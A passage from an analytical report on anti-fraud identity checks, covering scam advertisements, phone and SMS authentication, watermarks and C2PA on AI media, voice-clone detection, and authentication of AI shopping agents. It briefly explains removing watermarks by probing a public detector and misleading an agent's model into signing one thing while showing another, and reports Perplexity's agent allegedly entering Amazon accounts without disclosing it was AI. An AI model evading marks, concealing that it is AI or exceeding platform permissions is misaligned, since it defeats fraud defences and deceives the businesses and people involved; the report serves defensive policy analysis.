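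Taiwan's fine changed this calculation, because Meta otherwise gains very little from checking an advertiser. A supplier had quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per check. With a fine of $180,000, and ignoring lost sales, a $20 check saves Meta money on average if the advertiser has more than a 1 in 9,000 chance of running a scam advertisement that the regulator catches.

### Cleaning up the count instead of the platform

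Japan's experience shows that before-and-after figures for advertising can mislead. In 2024 Japanese regulators, too, were considering compulsory verification. Meta learned that the regulators were checking its performance by searching its public Ad Library, a database of the advertisements on its platforms, for celebrity names and common scam phrases. Meta's staff identified the most popular searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that appeared. Within months the staff were finding fewer than 100 in a week. A leading legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were declining, and Japan did not impose the rule.

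Meta's spokesman replied that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform, so fewer results mean fewer scams. That is true of the advertisements the staff found but not of those nobody searched for, and the search results stopped being a fair sample once Meta knew the search terms. Meta added the method to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. A regulator that uses a regulated firm's own database to measure the effect of an identity mandate may therefore record a fall in scam advertisements that users did not experience. Taiwan's own scanning system is probably harder to manipulate this way, although it too depends on what Meta lets it access.

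### Singapore's codes for online platforms

Singapore counts scams from police reports, which platforms cannot alter. In June 2024 it issued codes of practice requiring Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the second-hand marketplace Carousell to adopt anti-scam measures. Because the codes named particular companies, other platforms form a rough comparison group. The table gives the change in scam cases in 2025.

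| Service | Covered by the 2024 codes | Change in scam cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes | −45% |
| Telegram | Yes | −45% |
| Facebook | Yes | −40% |
| WhatsApp | Yes | −33% |
| Carousell | Yes | −25% |
| Shopee, a shopping site | No | −60% |
| Phone calls | No | −19% |
| TikTok | No | +38% |

The rise on TikTok looks like displacement. Cases there rose by about 700, while cases on Facebook and Instagram fell by about 4,800. If every additional TikTok case had moved from those two platforms, the rise would have offset about 15 per cent of their reduction. That is an upper limit for displacement from those platforms to TikTok, and criminals may also have moved to other services. Shopee had the largest fall in the table, which is a reason not to credit the codes with all of the improvement on the platforms they covered.

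TikTok cases then fell by 16 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), which by then listed TikTok as a designated service. Carousell, covered from the start, was the only designated service where cases rose, by 17 per cent. Singapore issued stricter codes in August 2026, including one for messaging and video conferencing, and has proposed raising the maximum penalty to S$10 million. The police list digitally manipulated video calls among the methods used in business email fraud, where losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. Email and video calls have no equivalent of the register for text messages.

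### Why open channels behave differently from card payments

Four features of a channel seem to matter most for whether an identity check reduces fraud there and for where the fraud goes.

| Channel | Gatekeepers | Can they refuse unverified traffic? | Who pays if nobody checks | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments in the EU | The buyer's bank, linked to shops by a few card networks | Yes | Usually the shop or its bank | Foreign shops; deceiving the buyer |
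| Phone calls in the United States | Thousands of phone companies, often several per call | Unsigned calls usually go through | The person called | Any unsigned route |
| Phone calls in France | French operators | Yes | The person called | An ordinary mobile number; a call in an app |
| Text-message names in Singapore | A few operators and one register | Yes | The person texted | iMessage, in the same list of messages |
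| Advertisements in Taiwan | Each platform, for its own advertisements | Yes | The platform, through fines | The same advertisement in another country |

The power to refuse whatever fails an identity check makes the clearest difference. Singapore's operators block false sender names, French operators cut off calls from false numbers, and Meta rejects unverified advertisers in Taiwan. Authorities report that the targeted abuse fell in all three cases. American phone companies have mostly passed unsigned calls on, perhaps with a warning, and after five years their regulator is still debating how to measure success. Similarly, fraud on French online card payments made without SCA fell sharply only after banks started to refuse those payments.

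A bank can decline a payment more easily than a phone company can block a call. When a bank wrongly declines a card, the buyer loses a purchase but can try another card, whereas a phone company that blocks an unsigned call may cut off a hospital whose switchboard runs on old equipment. Calls also pass through several companies, and one in the middle of the route can judge only its immediate neighbour, even if the call started several companies earlier. The FCC has proposed that companies investigate whoever hands them a call, an attempt to address this problem one link at a time.

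Outside payments, the cost of skipping a check also falls on different people. Card networks could make shops pay for fraud because every payment has a record, an amount and two banks that belong to the network. A phone company in one state has no comparable contract with a pensioner in another. Taiwan instead imposes a large fine per advertisement, which works on a company with a local business to lose. Such a fine would do less against a small phone company that can close and reopen under another name.

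The main weakness of identity checks on open communication channels is that criminals can easily switch to another channel. Moving from stolen card numbers to deceiving customers required different skills, and European and French data suggest that only part of the fraud moved. A scammer who switches from texts to iMessage can use the same script and fake website on the same victims. Authenticating one channel can still be worthwhile if the replacement persuades fewer people, but regulators who cover only one channel or country should expect much of the fraud they appear to prevent to move to others.

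Almost every scam has to end with money leaving the victim, so payment remains a narrower chokepoint than calls, texts or advertising. In Singapore, about four in five scams in the first half of 2026 involved a transfer the victim made personally. Banks therefore have a chance to intervene whichever channel the criminal used, although cryptocurrency accounted for 16 per cent of losses and some victims hand over cash or gold.

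Singapore's large banks have started to use their control of that point to authenticate phone calls as well. When a bank rings a customer, its app shows a notification at the start of the call, and the customer can check that it matches the call. This requires nothing from the phone companies and does not depend on the caller's number being genuine. Later in 2026, the police plan to pilot a single recognisable number prefix for calls from officers, but this relies on the phone network to stop others from copying it. App notifications protect only customers who already have the organisation's app and know that a call without a notification is false. They cannot help a grandparent who hears an imitation of a relative's voice.

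## Labels and provenance marks on synthetic media: audits and experiments

Legislators in the EU, China and California have taken another approach to imitated voices and faces. They require generative AI companies, and some users of the technology, to mark the output as artificial so that people, phones and platforms can recognise it.

### How the marks work

Suppose an advertising agency uses an AI tool to produce a ten-second radio spot in an actor's voice. The tool can hide a watermark in the sound itself. Digital audio is a list of numbers, thousands for each second. In a simple scheme, the toolmaker keeps a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, and the tool nudges each number up or down to follow it:

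y(i) = x(i) + a · w(i)

Here x(i) is the original number, w(i) is the pattern, and a is a change too small to hear. To check a clip, a detector multiplies each number by the matching entry in the pattern and averages the products. In unmarked audio the products cancel out and the average is close to zero, while in marked audio it is close to a.

Suppose a recording's sound typically swings by 1,000 units and the watermark nudges it by 20. At 16,000 numbers a second, chance alone moves the average over one second by about 8, so an average of 20 suggests a mark but could be chance. Over ten seconds, chance moves the average by only 2.5, so an average of 20 is almost certainly not chance. Short clips are therefore harder to mark reliably than long ones.

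*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several kinds of commercial image watermark. Some alter individual pixels. Others alter the mathematical form of the image that compression uses, which makes the mark harder to destroy but takes more computing. A third kind puts a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. A watermark stays with a clip when people copy it, but compressing or re-recording the clip, or passing it through another AI tool, can remove it. A public detector also makes removal easier, because people can alter the clip a little at a time until the detector no longer finds the mark.

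The tool can also attach a signed record to the file. The leading standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The tool writes down facts such as its own name and the use of AI, calculates a hash of the clip (a short code that changes if the clip does), and signs both with a private key K:

R = Sign(K; statements, hash of the clip)

Anyone can check that a trusted signer made a clip's provenance record and that its hash still matches the clip. As with signed phone calls, nobody can forge the record without the key, but it can be deleted without one because it is stored alongside the sound in the file. Social platforms often strip such data from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and screenshots don't capture it. A watermark or a database of fingerprints can reconnect a clip with its lost record if the toolmaker set this up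 in advance.

Finally, the agency can add a label that people notice, such as an icon on a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording.

| Mark | Who adds it | Who checks it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the signal | The generating software | Software with the right detector | Heavy compression, re-recording, deliberate removal |
| Signed record (C2PA) | The generating software, a camera or an editing program | Any software that supports the standard | Uploading to a platform that strips it, screenshots |
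| Visible or audible label | Usually whoever publishes the clip | The viewer or listener | Cropping the picture, cutting the opening seconds |

### Who must mark what

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. Providers must make the audio, images, video and text their systems generate detectable by machine as AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deep fake, meaning AI-generated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would wrongly appear authentic. This disclosure duty applies even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone.

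Under the EU AI Act, systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act, amended in October 2025, takes effect in stages from August 2026 to January 2028.

| | EU | China | California |
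|---|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the AI tool | Machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Hidden mark in the file, and a noticeable label where content could mislead | Hidden mark, optional visible label and free detector, if the tool has over a million monthly users |
| Person or firm that publishes | Must label deep fakes, unless the use is purely personal | Must declare AI content | No duty |
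| Platform that carries it | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for marks and tell viewers what it finds | From 2027, large platforms must show marks they find and not knowingly strip them |
| Sanction | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Penalties under existing laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the technical detail. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that signatories must normally apply at least two machine-readable marks, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets the Act's standard. They must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) that only C2PA currently fits the Code's description of signed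 metadata. It adds that fact-checkers still have to upload an image to each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Resemble.ai, which sells voice cloning. Companies that do not sign must show supervisors that their own measures are adequate.

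### Where the EU duties miss impersonation

The European Commission explained the scope of Article 50 in July in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, though supervisors will probably follow them. The guidelines exempt individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. An earlier draft would have denied this exemption to people who made a deep fake public, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*.

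A professional fraudster gets no such exemption, because the guidelines treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. They also cover a foreign company that puts a fake celebrity in an advertisement shown in the EU. The producer of a fake investment video is therefore legally required to label it as fake. An additional fine is unlikely to persuade someone who already risks prison for fraud to comply.

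The provider's machine-readable mark is more promising, because it does not depend on the fraudster's honesty. But Article 50 of the Act places this duty on whoever offers a finished system, not on developers who release only a model. A criminal can download an open model and run it with software that adds no mark. The Code also exempts text of under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from watermarking, which excludes almost all scam text messages.

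Someone must also look for the mark. Under the guidelines, "first exposure" to a machine-readable mark occurs when a person decides to verify a clip and opens a detector. A grandparent who gets a call from a cloned voice will not do that. The signed record is no use on a call either, since the phone network carries only the sound. A watermark might survive the phone line, but the listener's phone or phone company would have to run a detector during the call, and Article 50 puts no duty on either.

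Machine-readable marks are better suited to fake advertisements, because the platform handles the original file and can scan every upload. China requires platforms to do this. The EU guidelines only "strongly encourage" platforms to preserve marks, since a company that just carries other people's content is not a deployer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must separately reduce systemic risks, and the Commission expects marks to help.

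The AI Act's sanction also works differently from a payment liability rule. Under PSD2, a shop that refuses to accept SCA has to compensate the cardholder's bank, so it owes more when fraud losses are higher. An AI Act fine depends on whether a supervisor notices a missing mark and on the size of the company. For small firms the maximum is the lower of a fixed amount and 3% of annual sales, so an app with sales of €200,000 risks at most €6,000, however much a victim lost to a fake made with it.

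### An audit of 50 image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how widely companies marked AI images before the law required it. They chose 50 systems from top search results, app-store listings and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They generated at least two images with each, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and invisible watermarks that had a public detector, and read the companies' documentation for mentions of other watermarks.

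They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent. The breakdown below comes from their results for each system.

| Type of system | Systems tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps that openly use another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open models run on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
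| Apps that use an undisclosed model under their own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Not all of the 38 per cent marked their images dependably. Five of the 19 systems put a watermark in only some of their images. Another six relied on unsigned metadata alone, which anyone can delete. The team found both a watermark and metadata only in Google's Gemini. No system combined a signed C2PA record with a watermark that the team could detect, the combination the Code now suggests.

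The figure probably understates the share of AI images that carried a mark, because the team counted an obscure app the same as ChatGPT. Most large companies marked their images, and those companies presumably produce most AI images. The team may also have missed proprietary watermarks, and some metadata may have been lost because a few systems had no download button.

For fraud, the number of systems that don't mark their images matters more than the number of unmarked images. Honest users mostly pick a tool for its quality and price, but a criminal who worries about marks can choose any of the 31 systems without one, much as a card thief looks for a shop that does not ask for a second factor. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models power many of the apps, publish code for adding a watermark, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many of the apps built on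 those models. They therefore suggest moving the duty to the few developers of advanced models, who could build the watermark into the model itself. App makers would then have to work to remove the mark rather than to add it.

Nine systems put a visible label on their images, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four, or 8 per cent of all the systems audited, kept the label on. The team treated visible labelling as a duty of the companies that run the apps. Under the later guidelines, that duty falls on whoever decides to use the system to make a deep fake, so most of these companies now have to add only the machine-readable mark.

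Enforcement may be difficult because only 3 of the 40 companies whose location the team checked were listed in an EU country. The audit dates from 2025, so it provides a baseline for judging the law but no evidence of compliance.

### What happens after upload

Even if a mark is intact when it leaves the generator, a platform may remove it or not show it to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and only in the description, which viewers had to open. One video is too few to estimate how often each platform fails, but the result fits what Rijsbosch and colleagues observed, that platforms often strip metadata automatically.

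Platforms gain little by showing the mark. A label may make a video less engaging, and the platform does not bear the loss when a viewer believes a fake. Keeping the record also uses some bandwidth. Companies that both run a platform and train AI models do have a reason to want AI content marked, because models trained on generated images tend to get worse and the marks help keep those images out of the training data. But a company can use the marks this way without showing them to anyone.

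### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Listeners who see no mark have to rely on their own ears. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people can do this, using recordings of 220 American speakers. They cloned each voice from two short samples with ElevenLabs' commercial service, whose instant cloning plans started at $5 a month. The same company's software had produced a fake call from President Biden in January 2024 that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

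In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener said "same" every time when both clips were real and from the same speaker, 83 per cent of the time when one was a clone, and 11 per cent of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices.

In another experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after listening to examples of each. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A fifth of them did no better than chance on clones. Earlier studies, which used older cloning software, found accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent.

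Detection at these rates helps very little when clones are rare. Suppose 10 in every 100 calls use a cloned voice, and people judge them as they did in the experiment. They would suspect about 35 calls, 29 of them genuine. Among the 65 calls they trusted, about 4 would be clones. Careful listening would reduce the chance that a trusted voice is fake from 10 per cent to 6, but people would wrongly suspect about a third of genuine callers.

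People could be better or worse at detecting cloned voices in a real scam than in the experiment. Listeners did not know the speakers, while a grandparent may notice that a grandchild's phrasing is wrong. The clips averaged about five seconds, and accuracy was higher for longer ones. But the participants were calm and were listening for fakes, whereas a victim is frightened, hears the voice over a phone line and has no reason to think of AI. Cloning has also improved since 2024. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for an 85 per cent match with the original speaker, and warns that some banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity.

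### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled material. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) showed 5,271 people true and false news headlines. Some participants saw warnings on a portion of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But these participants found the unmarked false headlines more believable than did participants who saw no warnings, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, since participants could then see that unmarked headlines were unchecked.

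Another problem is that AI labels describe how content was made, not whether it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. An AI label therefore reduces an honest user's credibility to some extent, which is a reason to leave it off, and it would give a victim a weaker warning than a label about fraud.

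Both studies used written headlines, and neither measured whether anyone sent money. Someone already talking to a fraudster may react differently to a label, since the fraudster can explain it away, as a fake bank adviser does with the payment screen.

### What a missing mark tells the viewer

The implied truth effect is a mistake only if the missing mark carries little information. Suppose 10 in 100 clips are fake and 5 per cent of the fakes carry a mark. On average half a clip is marked, and 9.5 of the other 99.5 clips are fake, so an unmarked clip is still fake 9.5 per cent of the time. A viewer should trust it barely more than before. In general, if p is the share of clips that are fake and m is the share of fakes with a mark, the chance that an unmarked clip is fake is

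p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

If m rose to 80 per cent, the chance that an unmarked clip is AI-generated would fall to about 2 per cent. But m is an average, and fraudsters may mark fewer of their clips than other makers do. Suppose that 9 of the 10 fakes are harmless, such as advertisements and jokes, and 1 is a fraud. If the makers of the harmless fakes mark 95 per cent of them and the fraudster marks nothing, the chance that an unmarked clip is AI-generated falls from 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The chance that it is a fraud, however, rises slightly, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, because marking removes harmless fakes from the unmarked pool and leaves the fraud in it. Widespread marking could thus make people trust unmarked clips more without making those clips any safer.

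Labelling laws differ from payment authentication mainly in whom they rely on. Strong customer authentication (SCA) asks the genuine account holder for proof, and the bank can refuse everyone who lacks it, so a thief gains nothing by keeping quiet. A labelling law asks the maker of a fake to declare it, and nobody can refuse all unmarked clips because they include nearly all genuine recordings. The rules on caller numbers and advertisers are closer to payment authentication, since the honest caller or advertiser supplies the proof.

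### Signing genuine recordings

Copying the payment model would mean marking genuine clips instead. A camera can sign a picture when it takes it, using the same C2PA record that an AI tool uses. California's amended law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer users this option from January 2028. A newspaper can also sign a video when it publishes it. The table compares marking fakes with marking genuine clips, again with 10 fakes in every 100 clips, and assumes that no fake carries a valid signature.

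| Share covered | Marks on fakes: chance that an unmarked clip is fake | Signatures on genuine clips: chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 69% |

A signed clip can be identified as genuine even when only 5 per cent of recordings are signed. An insurer could therefore require signed photographs of damaged cars from its own customers without waiting for everyone else to adopt signing. Unsigned clips stay ambiguous until far more recordings are signed. If a platform received 10 fake clips and 90 genuine ones, and half of the genuine clips were signed, refusing unsigned clips would block all 10 fakes and 45 genuine clips. Few payment systems could survive refusing half of their honest customers, and the people refused would tend to be those with old or cheap phones.

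Signatures also share the limits of other forms of authentication. A person can point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake video, and the camera will correctly certify what it recorded. Criminals may steal keys or pay people to sign for them, as they pay SIM mules in Singapore. A real video of a real person can also advertise a worthless investment.

Signing genuine recordings can also compromise anonymity. Under the Commission's guidelines, a mark on AI content is information about how it was made, and providers should not process the creator's identity to add one. But a signature on a genuine recording has to come from somebody, such as the photographer, the publisher or the camera maker. If each phone had its own key, anyone could link all the videos from one phone, which would endanger a witness who films police violence. A key shared by many phones would protect the witness better,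 but if it were stolen, every picture from those phones would be discredited. Somebody must also decide which signers to trust, and might leave out a small manufacturer or a local newspaper.

### Calling back on a known number

Phone calls don't need a mark or a signature if the person called can check the caller another way. A grandparent who hears a grandson asking for bail money can hang up and call the grandson's stored number. This works however good the voice clone is, because the fraudster doesn't control the grandson's phone. Calling back is closer to payment authentication than any label is, because the real person has to respond through a channel set up beforehand, and no money is sent if nobody does.

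Contacting the real person to check a call fails when that person cannot answer, so fraudsters say that the grandson has been arrested, or that he has broken his phone and is using a friend's. A family can agree on a password for such cases, but the grandparent still has to think of checking while a distressed voice begs for help.

Companies can make the call compulsory, so that a frightened employee doesn't have to decide whether to make it. A British firm that makes 20 large transfers a month on a manager's instruction and requires a five-minute call back for each would spend 20 hours a year on the calls, or £600 at £30 an hour. Victims of chief executive fraud in Britain lost about £28,000 per case in 2025, going by UK Finance's figures, so the rule would pay for itself if it stopped one such fraud in about 47 years. It would also stop email frauds that don't involve AI.

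## Identity checks for AI agents: standards, pilots and early disputes

Calling back works when a caller claims to be a particular person, but an AI agent usually claims only to act for someone. Phoning that person before every task would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so card networks and technology companies are designing proofs of authority that an agent can carry. No mandate to identify agents has yet produced outcome data, so nobody knows how much fraud these proofs prevent. The evidence so far consists of specifications, pilots, legal analyses and a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

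### Four things a check could establish

In the earlier example, a program asks an airline to cancel a passenger's ticket and refund the fare to a different card. The airline could check which software sent the request, which passenger it acts for, what that passenger allowed, and whether the refund falls within that permission. Each check needs its own proof and leaves some fraud possible.

| What the airline wants to know | Possible proof | What can still go wrong |
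|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting | A signature made with the agent company's key | A criminal uses a reputable agent with a stolen password |
| Who the principal is | The passenger passes a two-factor check | The agent does something the passenger never asked for |
| What the principal allowed | A permission with limits, signed by the passenger | The agent ignores the limits |
| Whether this action is within the permission | A comparison of the request with the signed limits | Someone tricks the passenger or the agent into a permitted action |

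A password login answers only the question about the principal, and not reliably.

Researchers proposed identifying AI agents separately from their users before the card networks did. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, so that anyone dealing with it could look up what it is and who answers for it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third recording what the user has delegated to the agent. All three extend login standards that websites already use. In early 2026, the US standards body NIST was still gathering comments on how to adapt existing identity standards to agents.

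### How an agent signs a web request

Every request to a website includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the software, and the sender can put anything in it. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to put "Agent/" and its name in the string, tell the truth when asked whether it is a computer, and not imitate a person's typing speed. The same clause was still in the terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*. The clause helps Amazon recognise honest agents, but a criminal's program can use an honest agent's name. Amazon's own buying agent has no published way to verify its visits, so any program can pose as it, according to Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?*.

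Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, agents sign web requests much as American phone companies sign calls. For each request the agent uses its operator's private key, K, to compute

s = Sign(K; website, time, purpose)

The website checks the signature with the matching public key. A copied signature fails on another website and soon expires on the original one. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, this method is the foundation for the company's work with Visa and Mastercard on agent payments.

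Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent sends a signed message with up to three kinds of information: that it intends to browse or buy, whether the customer it acts for already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment details. The shop or its web host then checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe checking the signature as the shop's main task.

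The signature identifies the software well and gives the shop a hint about the principal, but it provides little information about what the principal allowed. Like an A-level attestation on a phone call, it confirms the sender's identity but not that the request is honest.

### One purchase while the buyer is asleep

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the permission too. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles, which one or more companies can fill: the shopping agent, the shop, the shop's payment processor, the "credential provider", which holds the buyer's payment details, and the "trusted surface", the screen where the buyer gives consent. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code because a language model could be misled into showing the buyer one thing and signing another.

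A man in Ghent asks his agent to buy walking boots in size 43 for at most €120 by midnight on Friday. The agent writes these limits into two documents called open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. The trusted surface shows him the limits, and he signs to approve them before going to bed. His signature also covers the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the permission.

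Overnight the agent finds boots for €104. The shop signs a record of the goods and the price. The agent then signs two closed mandates, which contain a hash of the shop's record, and sends the payment one to the credential provider. Leaving aside the split between goods and payment, the three signatures are

O = Sign(K_buyer; limits, agent's public key, expiry)

Q = Sign(K_shop; goods, price)

M = Sign(K_agent; hash of Q, amount, payee)

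The credential provider checks that the buyer signed O, that M was signed with the key in O, and that €104 is within the limit. It then releases payment details for this purchase. The shop checks that the hash in the agent's mandate matches its own record and that the boots satisfy the limits on the goods. Its processor confirms that the payment details belong to this purchase and takes the money. The shop and the processor then return receipts, which together with the mandates show what each party approved.

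| Signature | When | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, on the limits | Before the agent starts shopping | The principal and the permission |
| Shop, on the goods and price | When the agent has filled the basket | What the shop offered |
| Agent, on the final purchase | Just before payment | Which agent acted, and whether it kept to the limits |

Under the protocol, a company on an approved list of agent providers can sign for the buyer, so the buyer doesn't need to sign with his own key. The credential provider then has the company's word that the buyer approved the limits, which is weaker evidence than the buyer's own signature in a dispute where the company might be at fault.

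The check also works only for limits that ordinary code can evaluate. Code can confirm that €104 is below €120, but not that boots are "comfortable for someone with bad knees". The agent has to interpret that part of the request, and no signature shows that it did so sensibly. South and colleagues propose translating plain-language instructions into explicit permissions that people can audit, which helps only if the translation is right.

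### A signed limit compared with dynamic linking

If the buyer is present, AP2 works much like dynamic linking. He sees the finished basket and signs for one amount at one shop. If he is absent, he signs in advance for a range of possible purchases, and the agent picks one.

| | Dynamic linking | AP2 with the buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | One amount and one payee | Limits on many possible purchases |
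| When the buyer has to read carefully | At each payment | When setting the limits |
| What a criminal who controls the agent can do | Very little, unless the buyer misreads the screen | Make any purchase within the limits |

If the permission allows n purchases of up to A each, a criminal who takes over the agent can steal as much as n × A. That is €120 for the boots and €4,160 for a year of weekly grocery orders of up to €80. Limiting the permission to named shops reduces the danger much more than lowering the amount does, because the criminal can then profit only from a sale by a shop the buyer chose.

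AP2 lets an agent present the same permission again only if the first attempt was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, and a criminal might control the agent. A shop cannot see whether the agent has already used the permission elsewhere, so the credential provider or the card network also has to keep track. The specification recommends short expiry times as well.

Shops could also exploit the limits. A shop that knew the man would pay €120 would have little reason to offer him the boots at €104. Under AP2, the agent must therefore disclose only the limits needed to check the purchase.

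### Strong customer authentication when the payer is absent

European and British rules require SCA when an agent initiates a payment for a payer, unless an exemption or exclusion applies, according to the law firm Ashurst. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, adds that the authentication factors often need a person to be present and that the payer must know the amount and the payee. The man in Ghent knew neither the amount nor the payee when he went to bed. His bank could have authenticated him for a maximum of €120, but it had no single payee to link to the authentication code.

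Payment firms can work around this in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to send the finished purchase to the buyer's phone for approval, which keeps the protection of dynamic linking but loses much of the convenience.

They can also rely on exemptions. Under the exemption for remote payments of up to €30, an agent that buys a €25 item twelve times a month would have to ask its user to authenticate after every four or five purchases. The trusted-payee exemption suits an agent that always uses the same supermarket. The low-risk exemption is harder to apply because banks look for unusual devices and spending patterns, and an agent that shops at 3 a.m. from a data centre will look unusual until banks learn how agents normally behave.

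A shop could instead charge the card under a standing agreement, for which the buyer passes strong customer authentication (SCA) only once. Ashurst notes that setting up such an agreement through an agent would itself require SCA. These agreements were meant for payments that the shop starts, such as subscriptions, whereas an AI agent acts for the buyer. In France, their recorded fraud rate is also well above that of authenticated payments.

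So far, regulators have mostly asked questions. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA warned of new risks for retail customers as NatWest, Lloyds and Starling prepared trials with the regulator. At the start of 2026, British regulators still considered their rulebooks broad enough for AI, according to Linklaters' *Payments in 2026*. By March, the FCA was ready to consider whether agent payments needed new or changed regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). The Treasury's consultation on payment law, which closed in October, then asked about authentication and liability for these payments (Buckingham Capital Consulting, *FCA Regulatory Priorities for Payment Firms 2026*). Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Bank of England staff have also discussed whether a central authority should mandate agent identity.

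*Agentic Payments* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reports that agent payments in the EU were still at the pilot stage in March 2026. The Payment Services Regulation will keep SCA, and most of the detailed technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force (PwC Legal, 2026). If the regulation enters into force early in 2027, European firms may not know exactly how to authenticate a payer who isn't present until 2028.

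Liability is also unsettled. Shaping Tomorrow reports that agent purchases count by default as card-not-present payments without a liability shift, so a shop that accepts a properly signed purchase may still pay for the fraud. Such a shop has little reason to pay for the check, and American shops kept using magnetic stripes because they too had little financial reason to switch. AP2 produces evidence for disputes but leaves the rules for deciding them to others. All four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents, yet only 41 per cent of respondents in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* had high confidence in the liability arrangements.

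### Amazon, Perplexity and agents that do not announce themselves

Few agents seem to identify themselves reliably. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, reviewed 30 prominent agents and found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The index records what companies publish, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation shows.

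The main legal dispute concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon at the user's request. Amazon sued in 2025, alleging that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

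Nobody disputed that customers had asked Perplexity's assistant to shop on Amazon, but on 9 March 2026 a federal judge found that their permission was not enough when Amazon objected. The judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

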